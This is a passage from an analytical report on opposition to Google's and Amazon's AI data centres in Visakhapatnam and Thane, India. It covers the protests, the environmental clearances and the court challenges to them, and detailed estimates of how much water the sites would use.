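The campaign held online talks, listed in Stop Dirty Data Centers' *Webinars*, including a national solidarity session on 30 August and a lesson in removing Google's software from a mobile phone. On 6 September, Stop Vizag Data Centers held what it called India's first people's convention on AI data centres. Scores of people came, including students and technology workers. Sarma gave the main speech, on water. Sagar Dhara, an energy researcher, proposed that citizens carry out their own environmental appraisal of the projects. Sameer Bajaj, of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation, said that people did not trust the government on data centres because its numbers kept changing.

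Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push?* (2026) attributes what was apparently the same meeting to Green Visakha, so the groups probably overlap. According to Aruna's *Andhra Pradesh* (2026), speakers there said they were "not opposed to investment or digital infrastructure" but wanted an independent review of all the projects' combined effects before any went ahead.

By October, activists were demanding a moratorium on new data centres across Andhra Pradesh until there was more evidence of their effects, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests* (2026). A moratorium would most affect companies that have not started building. It might not stop Google, because work at its sites was already well advanced and they might not count as new.

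Green Visakha went further on 14 October, the first anniversary of the state's agreement with Google, calling for all permissions for AI data centres in the two districts to be cancelled and for construction at Tarluvada and Adavivaram to stop immediately. The group's treasurer said around 200 people, most of them in black, walked through heavy rain for what they called a "Black Day for Vizag". Student organisations and the Coalition for AI Regulation took part. The march ended with a ten-minute street play, *Datasura Vadhanam*, roughly "the slaying of the data demon", in which a devil divides people by promising them jobs.

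One of Green Visakha's complaints that day was weak. According to Mint's *Why is Green Visakha demanding a halt* (2026), the group accused the state of not following a planning framework for data centres from NITI Aayog, the national government's policy institute. NITI Aayog released that framework on the day of the rally, months after the state had approved Google's sites. The group's older complaint, that officials approved the projects without a full assessment or a public hearing, does not depend on the framework.

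The largest crowd figure reported in Visakhapatnam, a city of 2.5 million people, is 200. Thane's protests drew several hundred. The police may have kept some people away in Visakhapatnam. Location probably matters too, since thousands of flats stand beside Amazon's site, while Tarluvada is far outside the city.

Opponents of data centres did better in the local elections of 4 and 5 November, although not against Google. In Bhogapuram, two farmers, Alla Saroja and Godla Seshagiri, won ward seats as independents after campaigning against Reliance's data centre. "This victory is one for the farmers and one against data centres," Saroja told Meenakshi and Singaravel (2026), in *From US midterms to AP local body polls*. They reported that no political party had been willing to take up the issue there. Two wards are a small sample, but the result shows that voters will support opponents of a data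 centre where their own land is at stake. Green Visakha had planned to ask the candidates in Visakhapatnam's municipal election for their views, and activists tried to raise the subject in that campaign.

Later in November, CNA's *India's Visakhapatnam looks to Singapore for ideas to tackle water shortages* reported that residents had mixed feelings about the development and worried most about water. This seems closer to the general mood than the government's enthusiasm or the marchers' slogans.

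### What the state and Google reply

The state government told Reuters in August that the activists' claims were incorrect and misleading, but that "such protests are their democratic right". It promised to clarify the facts and to provide redress if any claims proved legitimate. The police broke up the gathering at the statue the same month. This undercut the government's position, because it can disagree with protesters about data centres and still let them hand out leaflets.

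Savage Minds reports that Naidu called the campaign "fake". In July the digital wing of his Telugu Desam Party argued with the Human Rights Forum on X after the singer Chinmayi criticised the use of temple land for one of the sites, according to The News Minute. Naidu also ordered action against people who had allegedly obstructed the project as fronts for politicians. He was concerned by reports that a court case over the land had used a dead farmer's name, according to *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests* in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard. Filing a case in farmers' names without their knowledge would be wrong, but it would not discredit the complaints that Kondamma and Ramakrishna made in person.

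Some officials have answered in more detail. After the September convention, K. S. Viswanathan, the state's director of information, answered The News Minute's questions about water, noise, forest approvals and jobs. In November Naidu assured an industry conference that water would be no obstacle, Jacob reports in *Water shortage won't hinder Visakhapatnam data centre growth*. Neither exchange let residents question officials, as a public hearing would have.

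At the same conference, Vaishali Nigam Sinha, a co-founder of ReNew, called residents' concerns "understandable", according to The New Indian Express's *Data centres must balance growth and environment*. She said companies should treat local communities as stakeholders. This is an easy position for ReNew to take at this stage, because it has not yet decided how its data centre will operate.

Google has been more conciliatory than Amazon. It told Reuters that it would follow the law, use air cooling to protect local water, and be "a quiet, unobtrusive neighbour". Alexander Smith, who oversees its infrastructure and energy in the region, told AFP in October that the company takes the public's questions seriously. He said that the watershed, the grid and the communities around its data centres "must be better off for our being here". He added that if supplying a data centre would take power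 from a community, Google either develops more power or does not build.

Smith also conceded part of the protesters' case. He said Google chose air cooling because its own water assessment "pointed to pressure on the local watershed". He also said independent assessments of water, power, ecology and noise begin 12 to 24 months before a project does. This project broke ground in April 2026, so its assessments should have been under way by April 2025, before officials surveyed the farmers' land. Google could publish them now without waiting for the state to order a study.

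## Environmental approvals and the court challenges to them

Officials approved the data centres in both cities without public hearings. This was probably legal, because India exempts building projects from hearings and treats data centres as buildings, but campaigners call it illegal. Opponents in Visakhapatnam have gone to court over one of Google's three sites. Their main argument is that the site is too close to a wildlife sanctuary for the state to approve it alone. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for building projects in 2025, and some of the opponents' less prominent complaints now look stronger.

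### How a building project gets clearance

The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Environment Impact Assessment Notification 2006 and Subsequent Amendments* (2006) sets the rules for environmental clearance. Its schedule lists the kinds of project that need clearance, such as mines, airports and paper mills, with size limits for many of them. Developers of listed projects must have clearance before they start construction or prepare the land, and until then they may only secure the site.

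The schedule has no entry for data centres. States clear them under item 8, which covers buildings, townships and "area development projects", so a data centre follows the same rules as a block of flats.

The national environment ministry decides on projects in Category A. Those in Category B go to the State Environment Impact Assessment Authority (SEIAA), which has three members: two experts and a serving state official. The state proposes the members and the national government appoints them. A committee of experts advises the SEIAA, which normally has to accept the advice. An application goes through up to four stages:

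1. In screening, the state's expert committee sorts a Category B project into B1, which needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA), or B2, which does not.
2. In scoping, the authority sets the terms of reference for the EIA, meaning the questions it has to answer.
3. In public consultation, the state pollution control board holds a hearing at or near the site and invites written comments. People can read a summary of the EIA beforehand, and the developer must then address the concerns they raise.
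4. In appraisal, the expert committee examines the application and recommends approval or rejection, and the authority decides. The committee has up to 60 days and the authority up to 45 more.

For buildings, size determines the category:

| Category | Who decides | EIA | Public hearing | Which building projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | National ministry | Yes | Usually | None on size alone |
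| B1 | SEIAA | Yes | Usually, but not for buildings | Townships and area development projects with at least 150,000 square metres of built-up area or 50 hectares of land (item 8(b)) |
| B2 | SEIAA | No | No | Buildings with 20,000 to just under 150,000 square metres of built-up area (item 8(a)) |

Built-up area means all the floors added together, including basements and service areas.

The notification exempts all projects under item 8 from public consultation unless they contain a Category A activity. Moving Google's Visakhapatnam sites from B2 to B1 would therefore have required EIAs but not public hearings, although the Human Rights Forum blames the B2 classification for the lack of hearings.

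### Two clearances in nine days

The News Minute reported that the Adani companies for Tarluvada and Rambilli applied online for clearance on 9 April 2026. The state's expert committee considered both applications the next day, with representatives of the companies and their consultant, Pridhvi Envirotech, present. The SEIAA granted both clearances on 18 April, ten days before Chief Minister Naidu laid the foundation stone. It put both projects in Category B2.

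The whole process took nine days of the 105 that the rules allow. A quick decision is lawful, and the committee has no environmental impact assessment to read for a B2 project. But the application form has dozens of questions, on subjects from stream crossings to electricity, and the committee had one day to study the answers for two data centres of 1 GW each. Its members could not have inspected the sites between the application and the meeting, because they have to give a developer seven days' notice of a visit. E. A. S. Sarma, the retired civil servant who has campaigned against the projects, seems to be right in saying that the committee had little time for a meaningful appraisal.

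Each project has a built-up area of about 149,000 square metres, less than 1 per cent below the limit. The Tarluvada site is much larger than the one at Rambilli, so the matching floor space is unlikely to be a coincidence. The companies probably designed both projects to stay under the limit. This is legal, and any rule with a sharp threshold encourages it.

The Human Rights Forum also objected that the projects had first appeared as a single facility (*HRF opposes data centre clearances*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Together they total nearly 300,000 square metres, twice the limit. This objection is weaker, because the sites are in different districts and can reasonably be assessed separately. The committee also knew about both, since it considered them on the same day.

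Later phases may be a bigger problem. The Tarluvada clearance refers to a "Phase-I", which suggests that more buildings will follow. If they take the total past 150,000 square metres, the company will need another clearance, but by then the first phase may already be built, leaving officials little choice but to grant it.

The conditions are light, and a large office block could have much the same ones. According to The News Minute, the companies must follow the rules on solid and electronic waste, treat their effluent, put solar panels on a third of the roof and plant trees along the approach roads. They must also report on their compliance every 1 June and 1 December.

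The day before the SEIAA granted the clearances, the state's IT department issued an order at Adani Infra's request. In it, the department promised that the government would "facilitate" any clearance the three sites needed because of the nearby wildlife sanctuary or a naval submarine base. The SEIAA is a separate body, but it was deciding on a project the state had already promised to help.

### The forest at Tarluvada and the early clearing at Mudasarlova

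The SEIAA acknowledged in its clearance for Tarluvada that nearly 90 per cent of the site falls within the Pedda Chukka Konda Reserve Forest. It approved the project anyway, because a map by the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, shows no forest there and the divisional forest officer had no objection. Sarma replied that a map alone cannot rule out a "deemed forest", land that counts as forest because of its character, whatever its official status.

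The 90 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the state's grant of about 200 acres at Tarluvada to Dalit families in the 1970s. The whole site is 266.6 acres, so if both figures are right, about two-thirds of it must be both family farmland and reserve forest. Perhaps the SEIAA used the wrong forest boundary, or perhaps the state gave the families forest land. Governments create reserve forests by formal declaration, so officials could settle the question by publishing the declaration and its boundaries. If the land is still reserved, the developer needs the national government's approval under forest law as well as an environmental clearance.

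The third site, at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova, received its clearance on 10 June 2026, also in Category B2. The clearance is for a 512 MW data centre costing Rs 17,700 crore, according to *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance* (Thyagarajan, 2026).

Work on Google's site in Visakhapatnam had apparently begun before the project received environmental clearance. The News Minute reported that the project still had no clearance when the Human Rights Forum complained of tree clearing after its visit of 18 May. The forum said contractors were also levelling land and laying roads, according to The New Indian Express's *HRF demands halt to proposed Google data centre works in Vizag*. The forum wanted criminal charges against every official and agency involved.

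The forum opposes the project, but its account is believable because a forest officer had given permission on 8 May to clear growth over 160 acres, ten days before the reported clearing. That permission does not replace an environmental clearance, which a developer needs before preparing the land. The company could argue that it was only securing the site, but levelling land and laying roads go well beyond putting up a fence. This is probably the best-founded complaint about the approvals, though it is less clear what a court would do about it now that the project has its clearance.

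### Thane's clearance

Amazon says that when it applied for clearance, it made documents including an environmental impact assessment (EIA) report public on PARIVESH, the national government's environmental portal. The company's public page does not give the date, category or conditions of the clearance.

The category was probably B1, because a B2 project does not need an EIA. If so, the built-up area must be at least 150,000 square metres, since the site is less than 25 hectares, well short of the 50-hectare threshold. Maharashtra has cleared data centres in Thane district under both item 8(a), for the expansion of an Nxtra data centre at Mahape (SEIAA Maharashtra, 2025), and item 8(b), for the expansion of an IT park at Airoli that includes a data centre (SEIAA Maharashtra, 2023). The Airoli developer received its terms of reference on 15 June 2022 and waited more than eleven months for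 its clearance, which came on 26 May 2023, while the Adani companies waited nine days.

Neither route would have required a public hearing on Amazon's project. The newspaper notices did not give Thane residents a say either, because under the notification a developer advertises its clearance after the authority has granted it. Local bodies also display a copy for 30 days.

The residents' petition, *Save Thane from Amazon Data Centre*, objects to development "without proper environmental scrutiny". There was some scrutiny, but whether it was proper depends on what the EIA contains and how closely the state's experts questioned it.

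Sanjay Raut, an opposition MP, has asked the government which permissions for Amazon's Thane data centre have lapsed. The environmental clearance is unlikely to have lapsed, because clearances for buildings last ten years and Amazon bought the land only in October 2022.

Residents of Thane therefore have something that people in Visakhapatnam lack, even though their data centre is the smallest of the four:

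| Site | Proposed size | Environmental clearance | Category | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | 1,000 MW | 18 April 2026 | B2 | No |
| Rambilli | 1,000 MW | 18 April 2026 | B2 | No |
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | 512 MW | 10 June 2026 | B2 | No |
| Thane | 422 MW | Date not given by Amazon | Probably B1 | Yes |

This happens because the rules measure floor space. For housing that works fairly well, since more flats mean more people, cars and sewage. The effects of a data centre depend much more on its electricity use, and a company can fit very different amounts of computing into the same building.

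### Does being near the sanctuary matter?

The Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary lies on the edge of Visakhapatnam. The first phase of the Tarluvada project is 1.53 km from the sanctuary, according to its environmental clearance. For the Mudasarlova site, opponents have given two distances in their court papers, 750 metres and 860 metres. Sarma and the Human Rights Forum argue that a Category B project this close to a protected area becomes Category A, so the national ministry should have appraised it.

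They are relying on the notification's "general condition". They cite a distance of 10 km, but the ministry has reduced it to 5 km for most kinds of project. The change makes no difference here, since both sites are well within 5 km. The argument fails because the schedule carries the note "General Conditions shall not apply" beside items 8(a) and 8(b), so the state still handles building projects, however close they are to a sanctuary.

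That note is the result of a long legal fight. The 2006 schedule did not mention the general condition beside item 8, and the ministry added an explicit exclusion in December 2014. The Kerala High Court struck down that amendment in March 2024 because the ministry had not followed the correct procedure. In August 2024 the National Green Tribunal, India's court for environmental cases, held that the general condition did apply to buildings and ordered national appraisal for all those within 5 km of a protected area. The ministry responded on 29 January 2025 with a new amendment that again excluded buildings from the condition.

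Vanashakti, an environmental group, challenged the new amendment in the Supreme Court and lost on this point on 5 August 2025. In *Vanashakti v. Union of India* (2025), the judges reasoned that the schedule lists the general condition beside every item it applies to, but had never listed it beside item 8. They also accepted that the national ministry could not handle building projects from every state, and described the SEIAAs as expert bodies well placed to handle them.

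Vanashakti won part of its case when the judges struck out the amendment's blanket exemption from clearance for industrial sheds, schools and colleges. They said that any construction of more than 20,000 square metres will naturally affect the environment. But by the same reasoning, industrial buildings are treated like other buildings, which suits the government of Andhra Pradesh.

A month later, a second bench of the Supreme Court of India agreed in *Confederation of Real Estate Developers Association of India v. Union of India* (2025) and held that the tribunal's 2024 order no longer stood. One developer in that case was building flats in Mulund, close to Thane, 1.06 km from a national park and a flamingo sanctuary. It had applied to the national committee for clearance because of that distance, but under the ruling it no longer has to. Its site is about as close to a protected area as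 Mudasarlova is.

Both judgments came more than six months before the Adani companies applied. The High Court and the tribunal must follow them, so the sanctuary argument should fail as long as the courts accept that a data centre is a building project.

Sarma told The News Minute, more broadly, that chief ministers nominate the members of state authorities, that these bodies are mostly not very independent, and that states use Category B to get quick clearances. The Supreme Court answered that the national government appoints the members, which is true, but it appoints them from the state's nominations. Whether such a body can be tough on a project that the chief minister is promoting depends on its members, and the judgments do not settle that question.

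### Two other ways to attack the category

Virag Gupta, a lawyer for one of the petitioners, told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that "the environment clearance is only for the building" and not for the data centre, Mint reported. He also complained that Google's name does not appear in the clearances.

Google's name is absent because the Adani companies hold the sites and made the applications. The application form does not support the point about the building, because it requires developers to describe the effects of operating the project as well as constructing it, including its water and energy use, noise and heat. The committee may have given the answers very little attention, but it was supposed to appraise the project's operation too.

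It is also unclear which category would cover a data centre if it were not treated as a building. The closest alternative is item 7(c), for industrial estates and parks, where the general condition does apply. But under a note to that item, an estate of less than 500 hectares falls under item 8 if it has large buildings or more than 50 hectares of development, provided it contains no industry that itself needs clearance.

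The 50-hectare limit may give opponents a better argument than the sanctuary does. Under item 8(b), an area development project of 50 hectares or more falls in category B1 regardless of its floor space. The state has allotted about 108 hectares at Tarluvada and about 65 at each of the other two sites, and all the companies that will develop them have "Data Centre Park" in their names. On a plain reading of the rule, all three sites might have needed EIAs.

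The state would probably reply that item 8(b) is for townships and similar layouts, and that a data centre is a building on a large plot. It has defended its classification of the Mudasarlova site by citing floor space. The clearances may also cover less land than the state has allotted. Even if opponents won this argument, the State Environment Impact Assessment Authority (SEIAA) would still handle the clearance, and there would still be no public hearing.

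This limits Green Visakha's case too. In October the group said that approvals without an EIA and a public hearing were not legally valid, Mint reported. It may be right about the EIAs but is probably wrong about the hearings. To get hearings, campaigners need the law to change or a government to hold them voluntarily.

### The High Court case

Bolisetty Satyanarayana, the national convenor of the activist group Jal Biradari, has filed a public interest litigation (PIL), a case brought on behalf of the public, in the Andhra Pradesh High Court over the Mudasarlova site. The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026) reported on 1 July that the petition sought to cancel both the environmental clearance and the allotment of 160 acres of temple land.

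At a hearing on 24 August, Satyanarayana asked the court to halt work until it had heard the case. He said that the government had done no environmental impact studies, that construction could irreversibly damage the forest and reservoir beside the site, and that Visakhapatnam had suffered water crises since 2015. He also said the data centres would not store or process Indian data (Pratap, 2026, *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment*), though this has no obvious bearing on whether the clearance is valid.

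The bench, led by Chief Justice Lisa Gill, told the state to ensure the work had all the necessary permissions and to file a single reply for all the departments involved, but it did not order a halt. "Environmental clearances cannot be given a go by," it said, meaning that they cannot be skipped. The court also recorded an assurance from the state's lawyer that officials were acting within the law and taking care to protect the environment. It appears to have issued formal notice to the other side by 14 September, when the legal news site LiveLaw covered the case (Verma, 2026, *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam*).

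On 6 October the court again let the company continue work, but "at its own risk and cost, and subject to the decision of this petition", according to the order as quoted by Mint. The court added that any investment made in the meantime "shall not vest any equities" in the company.

An equity here is a claim to fair treatment based on what someone has already done or spent. Without the warning, the company could build for two years and then argue that stopping a nearly finished data centre would be unfair and wasteful. The warning rules out that argument, so the company bears the loss if Satyanarayana wins.

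Mint describes this as a warning about the $15 billion project, but the order names only Vizag Hyperscale Data Centre Park, whose data centre at Mudasarlova costs Rs 17,700 crore (about $2 billion). The quoted words do not apply to the Adani companies at Tarluvada and Rambilli.

The order also has little effect on Google for now. In October its contractors were still demolishing structures, levelling land, cutting trees and building a boundary wall. The risk will grow as the buildings go up, and Google may hesitate to install expensive computers in a data centre that could still lose its clearance.

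The order allows work to continue without obliging the court to accept a finished building. Only a halt would have protected the trees on the hillside, because cutting and levelling come first and a later judgment cannot quickly undo them. The decision to let work continue did not indicate who the judges thought would win.

The state argues that Mudasarlova's floor space makes it a Category B project, which state authorities had the power to approve. The Supreme Court's judgments support the state on the sanctuary. The state's defence would be weaker if Satyanarayana can show that contractors prepared the site before 10 June.

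### The appeal in the National Green Tribunal

Boddu Ganga Rao, a former member of Visakhapatnam's municipal corporation, has also challenged the same clearance in the National Green Tribunal. Many of the arguments in the appeal are the same as the Human Rights Forum's. Thyagarajan reported on 16 October that the tribunal had asked the national government to respond and had set the next hearing for 26 October.

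Asking for a response is routine and is little indication of the appeal's chances. Rao argues that the site needed national appraisal because it is 750 metres from the sanctuary. The response will probably dispute this, since the environment ministry told the Supreme Court in 2025 that the rule requiring such appraisal had never applied to buildings. By Rao's own figures, the site is also 470 metres outside the sanctuary's eco-sensitive zone, a buffer in which the government restricts development.

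His argument about water does not depend on the category. He says the site is immediately uphill from the Mudasarlova reservoir, which supplies drinking water to the city, and that excavation could obstruct seven natural streams that feed the reservoir. He also says the SEIAA granted the clearance without an independent study of the catchment.

The application form asks about stream crossings and any land changes that would affect drainage. If the company deliberately left out the streams, the SEIAA could cancel the clearance, because the notification allows this when a developer conceals or misstates important facts. If the company declared them, the expert committee had to judge the danger to a drinking-water reservoir without a proper study. The law that set up the tribunal requires it to apply the precautionary principle, so Rao has a reasonable case for at least getting the study done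 now.

He also says the forest officer's 8 May permission lacked the approvals that forest law requires, and that the experts paid too little attention to electricity, water and noise. The forest complaint could matter most because a missing approval is easier to prove than a careless appraisal.

Rao's chances of winning outright still look poor. Environmental parties won none of their appeals in the tribunal between January and June 2026, while industry, developers and property owners won 58.8 per cent of theirs. The figures come from the South Asian Reporter on Environment Law's study of 119 appeals, described in Hindustan Times' *0% success rate for environmental parties in NGT appeals from Jan-June* (2026). Six months is a short period, and some of the losing appeals may have been weak. But a tribunal that rejected every appeal by environmental parties in that period is unlikely to cancel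 the clearance of a data centre that both the state and national governments want.

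## Water: how much the data centres would use and where it would come from

Amazon and Google both say they will cool their data centres with air. If they do, the four sites together will need less than 1 million litres of water a day, some of it treated sewage. With evaporative cooling, they could need more than 50 million. Water use therefore depends largely on whether anyone can make the companies keep to air cooling.

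### Why some cooling uses up water

A data centre's cooling system moves heat in two steps. Chilled air or liquid picks up heat from the computers, then equipment on the roof or in the yard releases that heat into the atmosphere. The second step determines how much water the data centre uses.

In an evaporative system, warm water trickles through a cooling tower while fans blow air across it. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest is reused. Evaporating a litre takes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so cooling 1 MW of computers this way evaporates roughly 36,000 litres a day. The operator also has to drain some water regularly, because evaporation leaves salts behind.

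An air-cooled chiller works like a very large household air conditioner. A compressor pumps heat out of a sealed loop into hot coils, and fans blow outdoor air over them, so no water evaporates. The drawback is electricity. A wet surface can get cooler than the air around it, which makes the compressor's job easier, and a dry coil can't. Das (2026), in *Data centres turn to air cooling to ease India's water woes*, reports that cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy and that water-cooled chillers use less power. Amazon agrees that cooling with water draws less from the grid. (The saving is smaller in humid coastal cities, where water evaporates less readily.)

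Amazon said the Thane site would have closed-loop cooling and air-cooled chillers, according to the India Today article excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The mention of air-cooled chillers makes the assurance stronger, because a closed loop indoors can still transfer its heat to a cooling tower outdoors, which evaporates water.

### Thane: 125 thousand litres or 12 million

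Amazon says the Thane data centre will use 125,000 litres of water a day, with 10,000 litres for staff to drink and wash with and 115,000 litres of treated sewage for the gardens. Protesters say it will use 12 million litres a day, 96 times as much.

The larger figure seems to have started as a claim about recycled sewage water. Activists told Free Press Journal that the municipal corporation had agreed to supply 12 million litres of it a day. The residents' petition, *Save Thane from Amazon Data Centre*, said only that the city was "reportedly" going to supply it. Amazon had told the state in August 2025 that it needed only 125,000 litres a day.

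Others left out the word "recycled". Jitendra Awhad, the opposition politician, compared the 12 MLD with a daily shortage of 30 MLD, according to National Herald's *Amazon data centre faces opposition as Maharashtra's water worries deepen*. In Senjo's report of their claim, the July protesters didn't mention recycling either. Anyone who heard only these versions would think Amazon was about to take drinking water equal to more than a third of the city's shortage.

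Only the agreement itself, which residents have asked to see, could confirm the figure. But 12 million litres is about right for a data centre of this size that cools with water. The table compares several estimates, assuming that the site draws its full 422 MW all day:

| Basis | Litres a day per MW | Thane, million litres a day |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's figure for Thane | 300 | 0.125 |
| Amazon's worldwide average in 2024 | 3,600 | 1.5 |
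| International Energy Agency estimate | 20,000 | 8.4 |
| Protesters' figure | 28,000 | 12 |
| Evaporation of water to remove all the heat | 36,000 | 15 |
| Uptime Institute estimate | 70,000 | 29 |

Amazon reported withdrawing a worldwide average of 0.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour its computers used. Hindustan Times' *State expands data centre footprint but appoints panel to probe environmental cost* gives the International Energy Agency's estimate of 2 million litres a day for a 100 MW data centre, but does not specify whether this includes water used at power stations. If it does, cooling alone would take less than 8.4 million litres. The Uptime Institute, a firm that sets data-centre standards, puts the need at 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt, according to Das. That is about twice what evaporation would use up, so it probably includes the water that operators drain away.

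Amazon's remark that its permit applications use early designs also suggests water cooling. The company doesn't mention the 12 million litres, but it may have first planned to cool the Thane data centre with treated sewage, or wanted to keep that option, and the city may have agreed to supply enough for that. Amazon still plans to cool some of its newest data centres around Mumbai and Hyderabad this way. The date of the agreement would help to test this explanation. If the city promised 12 million litres after August 2025, it was reserving far more than Amazon had said it needed, and either the city or Amazon should explain why.

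### What Thane would lose

Thane is short of 31 million litres of drinking water a day. The Indian Express reported that Thane's municipal corporation had written to Mumbai's twice in 2026 asking for more. Amazon's 125,000 litres a day equals 0.4 per cent of the shortage, but this overstates the effect because only 10,000 litres would be drinking water. Hindustan Times puts domestic use in Mumbai at about 135 litres per person per day, so 10,000 litres is what about 75 people use at home.

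City officials told The Indian Express that the treated sewage would come from plants at Kolshet and Majiwada. According to the *Treated Used Water Reuse Plan for Thane City* (2025), by the Thane Municipal Corporation and the Delhi research institute CEEW, Thane treats 241 MLD of sewage and reuses only about 5 per cent. (The 115 MLD that The Indian Express mistakenly gave for Amazon's gardens would be almost half of all the sewage the city treats.) The plan put the shortfall in public supply at 53 MLD, larger than the newspaper's later figure, but Amazon's share would be tiny compared with either.

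Dayanand Nene, who leads the protests, told The Indian Express that supplying "any water" to the data centre was bound to affect residents. That claim is hard to defend for treated sewage that nobody else is using. Even 12 million litres a day would be only a twentieth of the sewage the city treats.

Thane's sewage plants all stop at secondary treatment, in which microbes digest the organic waste. The treated water is good enough for gardens, but cooling would need a further stage. The city's plan puts the cost of upgrading at Rs 4.67 crore per million litres a day (MLD) over 30 years, or about Rs 56 crore for 12 MLD. That is roughly a thousandth of the reported cost of the data centre, so Amazon could easily pay it.

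The other complication is that treated sewage can replace drinking water elsewhere. The plan identifies uses for about 65 MLD in the city once the sewage plants improve, including parks, construction and commercial cooling. If Amazon took 12 MLD, there would still be enough for these uses. The main risk to residents is that the plants break down and the city tops up Amazon's supply from the drinking-water mains. The agreement should forbid that, which is another reason to publish it.

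Cooling with treated sewage might suit Thane better than air cooling, because it would save electricity without taking drinking water, so the design behind the campaign's most alarming number may be reasonable.

### Visakhapatnam: what the three sites have declared

Visakhapatnam needs 480 million litres of water a day but receives 410 million from its reservoirs and rivers, according to state government figures reported by The Straits Times. Rationing is common. In September, some communities in the Madhurawada area were getting municipal water only once every two or three days, CNA reported, and poor rain had dried up some of the wells that people use as a backup.

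The declared water needs of Google's sites are modest. The figures for Tarluvada and Rambilli come from their environmental clearances, as reported by The News Minute. Those for the third site come from its application, as described in the Human Rights Forum's *Adavivaram data center SEAC has no jurisdiction*.

| Site | Electricity (MW) | Fresh water (KLD) | Recycled water (KLD) | Total (KLD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
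| Tarluvada and Rambilli | 1,626 | 446 | 55 | 501 |
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | 512 | 246 | 61 | 307 |
| All three | 2,138 | 692 | 116 | 808 |

The 501 KLD for the first two sites is about 0.7 per cent of the city's 70 MLD gap. The fresh water for all three sites is 1 per cent of the gap, or about what 5,000 people use at home at Mumbai's rate. That amount would be noticeable in a village water scheme but is small for a city of 2.5 million.

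The Human Rights Forum called 307,000 litres a day "implausible by orders of magnitude" for a 512 MW data centre. The forum would be right if the site used evaporative cooling, which would need about 10 million litres a day at the International Energy Agency's rate. The figure is believable for air cooling, and per megawatt it is twice what Amazon expects to use in Thane. The forum also said that the site's environmental management plan described no cooling system. That is a serious gap, because the water figure can't be assessed without knowing how the operator will cool the computers.

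Google has since publicly promised to use air cooling. In October, Business Standard's *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, limit freshwater use* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the project, who said the design would avoid evaporative cooling and that about 80 per cent of the fresh water would go to landscaping, kitchens and workers' facilities. The article doesn't account for the other 20 per cent, which would be about 140 KLD.

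They also said the three sites would use less fresh water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, but did not say over what period. A pool holds about 2.5 million litres. At the declared rate, the sites would use that much in less than four days and about 100 times as much in a year. The claim is therefore correct for a single day but far too low for a year, unless the companies now expect to use far less than they declared.

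### Where the water would come from

Officials have named several sources for the water. In November 2025 the head of Tarluvada's village council said he had been told it would come from the Gambhiram reservoir, a stream called Jaggamma Gedda and the Polavaram project, a large dam on the Godavari river (Deccan Chronicle's *Google Picks Turlawada in Vizag for 308.65-acre Data Centre*). The clearances of April 2026 instead name the state's Rural Water Supply and Sanitation Department, as does the application for the third site. In August the state told Reuters that the data centres would use no water meant for rural or residential purposes.

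These statements are hard to reconcile. The state may have changed its plans after people objected, or the rural department may supply the data centres with water it does not count as rural supply. The Straits Times reported that the Human Rights Forum has filed three cases in the National Green Tribunal, arguing that the state never properly assessed the effect on a rural drinking-water scheme. If the water source has changed, the state could weaken those cases by amending the clearances to name the new source.

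Officials now emphasise separate industrial pipes. The forum said the state's answer confuses "the plumbing with the politics of water". A separate pipe would stop a data centre from lowering the pressure in household taps, but the data centre would still need a source of water.

The state has reportedly guaranteed the project's water supply for 20 years. The environmental group Green Visakha fears this will leave residents short of water. Supplying 0.7 million litres a day would put little strain on the city even in a drought, but supplying enough for evaporative cooling could strain it severely. Activists and officials have argued about the guarantee without saying how much water it covers.

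### The other data centres need much more

The state wants at least 6.5 GW of data centres around Visakhapatnam, and its estimates of their total water use keep changing. The estimates are in TMC, or thousand million cubic feet (1 TMC is 28.3 billion litres). According to the Human Rights Forum's *AP IT Minister's Defence of Hyperscale AI Data Centers Does Not Withstand*, the state's IT minister, Nara Lokesh, first spoke of only 1 TMC. Chief Minister Naidu said 3.5 TMC on 12 August, and a week later Lokesh said 3 TMC a year. Naidu gave the 3.5 TMC figure again in November, Jacob reported.

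Three TMC (thousand million cubic feet) a year is about 233 million litres a day, more than half of what Visakhapatnam receives now. For 6.5 GW of data centres, that is roughly 36,000 litres a day per megawatt, almost exactly the amount that would have to evaporate to remove all the heat. So the state seems to have planned for water cooling in every data centre. If they all used water at the rate declared for Google's three sites, they would need about 1 per cent of the three TMC.

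The state may only be planning for the worst case. M. Sribharat, who represents Visakhapatnam in the national parliament, said the city's supply would be safe even if every new data centre used water for cooling, according to The New Indian Express' *Visakhapatnam will have enough water for domestic, data centre needs*. He expects Polavaram to raise the city's capacity from 500 MLD to around 2,100 MLD. The city would need about 1,500 MLD by 2040, leaving a surplus of about 600 MLD, more than twice the state's estimate.

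But Sribharat's starting figure is already well above the 410 MLD that the state says the city receives. Naidu says Polavaram could bring Visakhapatnam up to 100 TMC a year, nearly five times the increase Sribharat described. He expects the project to be working by March 2027, before Google's first phase opens. The Human Rights Forum wants to know how much of this water the state has formally set aside for data centres, whether farms and homes would come first in a dry year, and who will pay for the pipes.

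The forum has good reason to doubt the timetable. Another scheme to bring Godavari water to the region, approved in 2009, was 0.27 per cent physically complete according to the state's own 2024–25 survey. If Polavaram is late, the city should not approve water-cooled data centres in the meantime. Desalination is a possible substitute, but it takes a lot of electricity, as E. A. S. Sarma, the former power secretary, told CNA.

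India has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 4 per cent of its water resources, according to World Bank figures that Das cites. Das also gives an estimate that Indian data centres used 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will use 358 billion by 2030. The 2025 figure looks too high for cooling alone. India had about 1.6 GW of data centres in mid-2026, and even at the Uptime Institute's rate they would use only about 41 billion litres a year. The estimate probably includes water used to generate their electricity, in which case it would be a poor guide to how much the data centres take from local supplies.

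### The Mudasarlova reservoir

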